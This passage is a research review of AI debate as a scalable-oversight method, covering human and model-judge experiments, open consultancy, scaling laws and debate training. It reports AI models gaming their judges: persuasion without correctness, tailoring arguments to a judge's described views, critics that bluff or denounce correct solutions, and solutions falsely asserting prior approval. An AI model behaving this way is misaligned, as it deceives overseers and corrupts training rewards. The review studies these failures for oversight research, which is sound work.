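Judges often start with an opinion on questions that matter, and a debater can appeal to it, whereas they have no strong views about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore chose 121 factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o that could cite relevant source documents. Judges gave a verdict before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

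| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

In a study by Rahman and colleagues, debate improved mainstream judges and sceptics by the same seven points. The study reported that debate was most beneficial for mainstream judges because it beat consultancy by 15 points for them, compared with a non-significant 5 points for sceptics. These leads differed because consultancy misled mainstream judges badly. When a consultant argued against a judge who had been right, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for sceptics.

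The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, so a person's general attitude to the pandemic is evidently a poor predictor of whether they will be right about specific questions, such as how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The experiment shows that debate can help people who disagree with each other, but it is only a weak test of whether debate can overcome a false belief.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026 by Carro and colleagues, made that test more direct. Its 507 participants considered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. They first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. Roughly half chose the false statement. They then judged two more specific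 claims, each consistent with one of the general statements. In the supersonic example, one claim was that the United States restricted an existing market when it banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it gave up on research that had proved unviable.

The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The judges knew less than the model about the subject, but no text was hidden from them. Each judge took part in only one session, either reading three rounds of debate or questioning a consultant for three rounds, and then answered the specific question again. The main comparison involves 172 of the participants.

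| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). As the middle rows show, consultants corrected 16 of the 39 judges who had been wrong, a slightly larger share than the debaters' 19 of 54, but they misled 18 of the 41 who had been right, compared with 4 of 38 for debaters. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern among mainstream judges, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of consultancies and 9 per cent of debates. In both studies, the presence of an opponent mostly helped by keeping judges who were already right from being misled. In the 2026 experiment, consultancy also raised judges' average confidence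 from 57 to 73 per cent, while their accuracy fell slightly.

By chance, the judges assigned to debate started ten points lower and had more room to improve. With so few judges, the final nine-point gap between the two groups could easily be accidental. Accuracy was also modest for a choice between two options. Judges who began with the false general belief improved greatly, from 20 to 44 per cent, but were still wrong more often than right. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

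Another 89 participants read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, about as often as those asked about the claim they had read about. This was not significantly better than guessing, so the similarity is not good evidence that judges had revised their general belief.

After the experiments, the researchers sorted 216 judges who had read the same debates into 72 groups of three and combined their verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent afterwards, the highest in the study. With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. The judges never met, so the result shows what a panel might achieve if its judges' errors were sufficiently independent.

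Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, 127 people read a debate and then talked about it in small chat groups. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent after reading the debate, though this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and was 62 per cent after the discussion. In another condition, each participant talked with two language models, and accuracy rose from 54 to 57 per cent, which could be due to chance.

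Carro and colleagues also had language models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 judge the debates, and in most settings these models did not gain nearly as much as the human judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. When the researchers told models beforehand to hold a true or false general belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained seven and ten points from debate, and the other three large models hardly changed.

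This contrasts with the results of Khan and colleagues, whose model judge gained 28 points, and of Rahman and colleagues. Rahman's model judges, when given a human participant's beliefs and background, reached 78.5 per cent after debate, eight points more than the people themselves. Carro and colleagues suggested that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Khan's model had no information about what happened in the story. The 2026 models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so a debate could give them little new information but could still lead them to abandon a correct answer.

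## Experiments with model judges and no training

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model weaker than the debaters as the judge. The gap in ability between judge and debaters represents the gap between a person and a more capable future system. Using a model as the judge also allows much larger experiments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million calls to language models for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

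The 2018 proposal also had a model judge most debates, but Irving and colleagues planned to train that model on human verdicts and check it by showing people the same debates. Kenton's team at Google DeepMind, like most later researchers, instead prompted ordinary chat models to act as judges. The only human judgment in such an experiment is whatever the model absorbed in training, so the results cannot show whether a person would have been persuaded.

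Model judges also often favour an answer because of its position, and Kenton and colleagues found that this bias was stronger in debates than in other formats. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues had accepted a lone consultant's answer about 90 per cent of the time. Since the consultant argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases, such a judge could be right little more than half the time. Some of debate's large lead over consultancy in that study therefore came from the judge's unusual tendency to agree with the consultant. Model judges can also make debate look less useful than it is with human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that people learned from debates that gave most model judges little benefit.

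### Debate without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps when the judge lacks ability rather than information. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections and reduced every question to a choice between the right answer and one wrong answer. In three collections, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, everyone had the same information. The ninth included images, which the judge could also see. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, each assigned one answer, debated for three rounds, and four models served as judges.

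| Type of question | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | Debate better | Debate better, except with Gemma 7B, the weakest judge |
| Same information for everyone | Debate better | Better with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

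When judges and debaters had the same information, the most informative results came from using GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro slightly or not at all. On tasks that normally hid the article from the judge, every judge still did better when it could read the article than when it heard a debate about it.

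Most changes to the format made no difference. One round worked as well as three, and asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict either had no significant effect or made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that a weak judge's own reasoning led it to disregard better reasoning in the debate. They also suggested that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models tuned to answer questions, and that some training as a judge might help.

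Stronger debaters made judges more accurate on questions about articles the judges couldn't see, as Khan and colleagues had found with stories, but the effect was much weaker on the other questions. This fits the view that debate helped in the story experiments mainly by giving judges facts.

### Who chooses the sides

Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to lie in their own experiment, although their rules let both debaters tell the truth. They did this because, if an honest player can beat every liar, honesty is the best strategy and a debater trained to play optimally should become honest. They also recommended assigning roles at random to human players, since two people might both be inclined to tell the truth.

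Assigning one debater to argue for the wrong answer is a reasonable way to test the rules of debate. But in consultancy, a lone adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed a stronger baseline in which the adviser picks its own answer and is rewarded during training for convincing the judge. After training, the user accepts the adviser's answer.

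Roger argued that this can work even with an adviser inclined to deceive, as long as the truth is easier to argue for. It can also beat debate when arguments for the truth are slightly more convincing on average but the effect of any single argument on the judge is mostly luck. A debate compares one argument for each side, so the truth wins only a little more than half the time. An adviser trained on many such questions learns that arguing for the truth gets a higher reward on average, so it does that every time.

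On some questions the falsehood is easier to argue for. An adviser that can pick its side and knows this can choose the falsehood every time, whereas one assigned a side at random still argues for the truth in half of the cases. Akbir Khan objected that there is no reason to expect the truth to be more convincing when nobody argues back. A model can make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who hears only one of them may accept it, whereas a judge in a debate has to compare the two.

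Michael replied that the even split starts both methods at 50 per cent, which shows how much useful information each gives the judge. If an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge can score 90 per cent by always agreeing, without supervising anything. He added that a properly trained debater would also learn which answer to defend, so researchers should compare open consultancy with an open form of debate. Roger accepted that the random version makes sense for checking whether debate works at all.

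Kenton and colleagues used their existing transcripts to compare open versions of consultancy and debate. They kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have picked, and applied the same rule to the debates. On questions where everyone had the same information, the model's own pick was right 84 per cent of the time.

In open consultancy, judges tended to agree with the adviser whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they caught far more of the model's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. Judges were no more accurate with open debate than with open consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate. This counts against debate for someone who only wants answers, but in training the kind of error also matters. A judge who always agreed with the model would be right 84 per cent of the time in this setting, but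 would reward every mistake, so the model would learn nothing about which answers were wrong. Even in open debate, the experiment forced the second debater to disagree, so it did not test the case in which both defend the same answer.

### What the debaters believe

Another drawback of assigning sides by the answer key is that a model assigned to the wrong answer may believe it, in which case the experiment reveals little about lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied this with moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no answer key. They asked four models about 300 such questions, five times each and again in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model's view was stable.

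All four models won more often when they defended their own view. This supports the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" (2018), that lying is at a disadvantage, but it also means that experiments with assigned liars may exaggerate the advantage of truth. A model told to defend the wrong answer is often arguing against its own view, which makes it less persuasive. A model that held the false view might be harder to beat.

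The judge's own opinions may explain part of this result. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the same side of a question whoever was arguing in about 78 per cent of consultancies and 85 per cent of debates. If it shared many opinions with the debaters, they would have won more often when defending their own views, even without arguing better. In a separate comparison that also supports this explanation, GPT-5 read pairs of arguments by the same model, without knowing that model's views, and rated the arguments against those views as clearer and more relevant.

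Carro and colleagues also described the judge to the models and then let them choose a side. They told one model, which put duty above retribution, that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the described judge would like, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. So letting debaters choose a side does not guarantee that they will defend what they believe. The 2018 proposal relies on the opponent to stop flattery from winning, and these models had not been trained against an opponent.

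### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, tests debate without assigned sides. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and may agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge can see the whole problem. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

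Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could look accurate by approving everything. The researchers therefore used a measure called macro-F1. For correct solutions, the F1 score is

2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of correct solutions approved, b the number of wrong ones approved and c the number of correct ones rejected. The same calculation for wrong solutions gives another F1 score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60.8 per cent of solutions are correct and the judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 60.8 per cent, but its macro-F1 is only 37.8 per cent, because it scores zero on the wrong solutions.

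| Debaters and judge | Task | Solution only | Solution defended | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
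| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the top three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points. The improvement came mostly from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. That is valuable in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

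Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. That opening statement is much closer to the single critiques that Saunders and colleagues tested than to a long debate.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the other two pairings, they were about equally good, so the judge had little to learn from the critic. The successful judges also checked the critic's claims themselves. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, they did so in at least 91 per cent of debates. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates, where it mostly summarized what the critic had written. There were only five pairings, and each had both features or neither, so the experiment cannot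 show which feature matters or whether both simply reflect more capable models.

Later evidence also casts doubt on how much the checking contributed. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and that the judges' behaviour was "likely just rubber stamping". Some of the drop is probably because problems that mislead the critic are harder. But in the successful pairings, the judge's score was also within three points of the critic's. A reward produced this way is roughly as reliable as the critic, which is a copy of the model being supervised.

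The same update added competition mathematics and reported five successes in eight pairings. In one of these, the gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 on mathematics after debate and 68.2 after consultancy, but 75.0 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and debate only brought the score back to about what it was without the defence.

In a discussion of the update, Michael worried that macro-F1 would favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges say yes more often. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting ordinary accuracy, which debate had raised by 11 points in both logic pairings and by 8 points for the larger Qwen pair on code. These gains are smaller than those in macro-F1 but still significant. Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree is no longer an adversary, and that the format was closer to an assisted grader than to debate.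 The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial, since it still uses a second model to expose flaws but no longer makes one side's win the other's loss.

### Letting the debaters settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models try to reach agreement. They used 620 cases in which two different models disagreed on a difficult academic question and one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model gave the final verdict.

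| What the judge had | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models and questions. Debate also did worse than two sets of arguments written independently, so the exchange between opponents seems to have confused these weak judges. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

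The judge contributed very little to the collaborative result. The two models agreed by the end in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have given the right answer 64.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the judge did. The study therefore shows that two capable models can often resolve a disagreement, but it is weak evidence that a less capable supervisor can oversee them.

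Jiang and colleagues assumed that the models were trying to find the truth. They argued that dishonest models would defeat both debate and collaboration, and they warned of "agreement traps" in which both models settle on the wrong answer. A debater is rewarded for exposing an opponent's false answer, but two models rewarded for agreeing have no such incentive. Irving and colleagues had rejected shared rewards for that reason.

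### How the gap in ability matters

A supervisor will eventually face systems far stronger than itself, so one good result with a particular pair of models is not enough. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success changes with the gap. They borrowed the Elo system from chess and gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. If the judge is rated G and the debater H, the judge's chance of reaching the right verdict is

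1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but they were no better at defeating a judge when they debated. This is encouraging because stronger debaters did not make the judge's task harder. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth set, neither the models' ratings as judges nor their ratings as debaters changed much with capability.

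Engels and colleagues then used the ratings to model a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Oversight must succeed at every step. For a final system 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, they estimated a 51.7 per cent chance of success with debate, and between 9 and 14 per cent with three other tests of oversight, such as finding malicious code hidden in a program. Debate's higher figure is mostly due to the scoring. A judge who guesses at random is right in half of all debates, so 51.7 per cent is barely better than chance, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other tests.

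### From a prompted debater to a trained one

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes between using a method such as debate to catch a model's false statements and using it in training to make honesty the model's best policy. Experiments with prompted models give fairly direct evidence about the first use, at least for similar models and tasks. For the second, they measure how accurate the reward would be when training begins.

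High judge accuracy is useful because it means training would at first push the model in the right direction, but it can hide a flaw that training would magnify. For example, a misleading style of argument might always fool the judge but appear in only 2 per cent of debates, so it would lower the judge's measured accuracy by at most two points. Training could lead debaters to use that style in every debate, or it could reduce the error by teaching honest debaters to expose it. An experiment without training cannot show which would happen.

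In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to imitate training pressure without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated how likely each solution was to be correct. The researchers could select the solutions the judge rated highest, much as training would favour them, and check whether they were correct. They could also select the critiques that most lowered the judge's estimate, to test each solution against a strong opponent.

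The procedure is called best-of-n. Rank N solutions from worst to best by the judge's score, draw n of them at random with replacement, and keep the highest. The chance of ending up with the solution at rank r is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions, ten draws include the judge's favourite about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw.

On ten programming questions, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly produced answers that won more often but were less likely to be correct. This is judge hacking, in which a system wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. When the judge also saw a critique, selection improved accuracy. On logic puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and logic but hurt on formal mathematical proofs, where letting the model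 reason for longer worked better than adding debate.

Choosing the most damaging critiques rather than any critique made no measurable difference. If that also held in training, the critic would not need to improve alongside the proposer, and much of the case for self-play would disappear. But the main experiment covered only 28 questions, which cost about $500 each, and its margins of error were too wide to rule out a modest benefit. Arcadia's researchers also suggested that a stronger critic might matter only after the proposer had learned to beat the fixed one.

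Best-of-n also handles each question separately, so it can find an argument that fools the judge about one program, but the model doesn't learn from it. With reinforcement learning, the model learns from what worked on earlier questions, so it might find a trick that fools the judge on all of them.

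## Experiments that train models by debate

The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues was to train debaters on whether they win or lose. A few groups have now tried this with language models, updating the weights according to the judge's verdicts. Their experiments come closest to the original proposal because they show what a model learns when it is trained to win.

These experiments still differ from the original proposal in several ways. The debaters begin as pretrained models that can already argue, whereas Irving and colleagues imagined starting from random play. The judge is a language model, usually with fixed weights. Most debates consist of a solution and one critique, sometimes with a rebuttal. The researchers also use questions with known answers, so they can tell whether training makes the debaters more truthful or only more persuasive.

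### Self-play on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to find that training debaters to win also makes the judge more accurate. Anthropic had earlier trained debaters on 1,586 questions about QuALITY stories, as described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), but according to Arnesen, this produced no significant gain.

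Arnesen and colleagues used the same kind of question. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could read the story, while the judge saw only their speeches and the passages they quoted. The researchers assigned one copy the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each copy wrote an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, then read the opponent's speech and wrote a second one.

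The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from the experiments of Michael and Khan, much as the 2018 proposal described. Before this training, the model agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant defended the right answer only half the time.

Training the debaters took four steps.

1. Two copies of the model debate a question, and the researchers pick one side at random to learn from.
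2. Whenever that side speaks, it writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each.
3. At the end of every branch, the judge states its confidence in that side's answer. The reward for a speech is the average confidence over the branches that follow it.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce the better speech of each pair.

Two turns give three pairs of speeches, so 1,252 questions debated from both sides yielded 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training. The method is a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. The usual version records only which output was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by training the model to prefer the first speech with probability

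1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two speeches. If one speech leaves the judge 70 per cent confident and the other 50 per cent, the target is 80 per cent. If the figures are 52 and 50 per cent, the target is only 53 per cent.

The trained debater won 67 per cent of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31 per cent for the version before self-play. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with trained debaters than with untrained ones (p < 10⁻⁶), even though the reward never depended on which answer was right. The researchers also trained a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent. This training increased how often the judge sided with the consultant from 36 per cent of the time to about half, but did not make the judge more accurate.

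The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before training. The consultant tended to quote less, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge, without special training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that consultants had partly learned tricks that worked on the original judge in particular.

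But the debaters' replies to each other mattered little. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant, 75 per cent with two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's case, and 77 per cent with debate. Single-turn debates, which left no room for replies, worked as well as two-turn debates. Training against an opponent seems to have helped by encouraging better use of evidence, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one.

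The experiment also leaves out the part of the proposal meant to produce honest answers. The researchers assigned the sides, so the model learned to defend whatever answer it received without learning which answer to give.

### A training game for readable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models in a related game with a different aim, which was to make solutions easy to check. When they trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, it became accurate, but its solutions grew long, it worked through each problem in several ways, and its writing eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling whether it was correct.

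In the game, a large model called the prover writes solutions and a much smaller verifier scores how convincing they are. The prover is rewarded most for convincing solutions that are right when it plays the helpful role, and for convincing solutions that are wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. Each round starts by training a new verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds, using the true answers. The prover then trains against that verifier.

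Over successive rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The improvement on the helpful prover's solutions gives some support to using model judges in place of people, because solutions written for a small model might not have been easier for people to check.

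The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining computation. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

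Unlike debate, this game needs the correct answers to reward the prover and train the verifier, and it deliberately trains a model to deceive. The verifier also sees one solution at a time, with no opponent to point out flaws in it. Retraining the verifier on the deceptive solutions that fooled it is a useful defence, but there would be no labels for this on a task nobody can check.

The final helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call a legibility tax. To reduce this loss, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose first training one model to solve problems and then training a second to translate the first model's solutions into a form that is easy to check.

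### A critic that learned to bluff

Two experiments in 2026 came closer to the original debate game by letting the model choose its own answer. Wells and colleagues ran one, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports the other. In both, one copy of a model solves a mathematics problem, a second copy criticizes the solution, and another model judges whether the solution is correct. The critic's reward rises when the judge rejects the solution. The researchers knew the true answers but did not use them to reward the debaters.

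The debaters in Wells and colleagues' experiment were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and their judge was Llama 3.1 8B. In one version the critic spoke once, and in the other the proposer could respond before the critic spoke last. The researchers compared both versions with a floor, which they called consultancy, where they rewarded a proposer for winning the judge's approval without a critic. This proposer chose its own answer, so the baseline is closer to Roger's open consultancy than to the usual kind, in which answers are assigned. They also compared both versions with a ceiling, where they rewarded the proposer for matching the true answer.

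In both debates, the proposer's accuracy rose while staying between the floor and the ceiling, as the researchers had hoped. When the judge was a copy of Qwen3-30B, the different kinds of training gave similar results because that judge was nearly perfect from the start.

Meanwhile, in the longer debates, the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions after the first 50 steps of training. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, even correct ones. It also learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and then denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer respond. The rules encouraged this judge hacking because the critic got no reward for admitting that a solution was right.

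The proposer could keep improving because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose that, after the critic's attacks, the judge accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Correct solutions then earn four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, even though most of them earn none. The useful signal disappears only when the judge rejects correct and wrong solutions equally often.

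This evidence is preliminary. The comparison comes from one run of each kind, and Wells and colleagues had put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

DeepMind's experiment is larger and tests whether debate can prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing the task well. This often happens in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where the reward comes from a model's verdicts. The longer a system trains against the same judge, the more of that judge's mistakes it can learn to exploit.

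Both debaters, Alice and Bob, were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model given different prompts. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers never updated. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and the judge could solve about two thirds of them on its own. The larger model began slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

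| Protocol | What determines the reward | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary RLAIF) | The judge reads Alice's solution | r | – |
| AB | The judge also reads Bob's critique | r | 1 − r |
| ABA | The judge also reads Alice's rebuttal | r for both of her turns | 1 − r |
| Training on true answers | A program checks Alice's final answer | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | – |

The judge voted eight times on each debate, and r is the share of votes for Alice. If she won six votes, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Both could reason privately first, but Bob's visible critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. As in the 2018 proposal, only Alice's first response matters after training.

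To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, it scores 0.63. If Alice then learns to persuade the judge, so that it accepts 69 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, its score falls to 0.29, although her average reward has gone up.

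This is roughly what happened under ordinary RLAIF. The judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily, and Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the correlation lasted much longer, and her accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| RLAIF (A) | 72.6% |
| Debate (AB) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

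Training on true answers beat RLAIF by 4.7 points, and debate beat RLAIF by 2.1. The performance gap recovered is therefore 2.1 / 4.7, or about 45 per cent.

A gain of two points is small, and the estimate comes from only three RLAIF runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, so this figure is too high. They considered it more important that debate kept its accuracy. They could find the best point to stop RLAIF only because they had the true answers. Someone training a model without true answers would not know when accuracy had begun to fall, so debate's practical advantage could be larger than two points.

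### What the players learned

Under ordinary RLAIF, Alice learned to write solutions as though the judge or Bob had already approved them. About 90 per cent of solutions used this trick when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by the time it was 60 per cent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile in order during the day, each on top, and the secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the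 afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places among them or be absent, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over all 128 choices gives 704. The judge accepted Alice's solution, which included the claim that "Bob can't find flaws", although no Bob took part in this run.

In one debate with a 100-word limit, the critic worked as intended. Alice was looking for the smallest value at which a cubic equation has three positive solutions. Her answer was the value that just met a condition on the equation's slope. Bob, the critic, pointed out that the equation has only one real solution at that value, and the judge ruled against Alice.

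Bob did not always argue this well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post about the experiment, describes critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which Bob demanded that the judge reject a supposedly catastrophic flaw. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether numbers had to be real. Bob's usual instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded, and he ended up arguing the same way as when he was instructed to attack.

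The word limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues concluded that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit of that length may suit competition problems better than disputes about large programs.

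Another test suggests that the judge limited Bob's learning more than his own ability to find mistakes did. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or it may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

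### Weaker judges, misleading prompts and fixed critics

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely more on the debaters. A rebuttal had made no difference under the normal judge, but it helped under the weakened one. The weakened judge stayed most reliable with ABA, less so with AB and least with A, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With ABA, Alice became almost as accurate as she had with AB under the normal judge.

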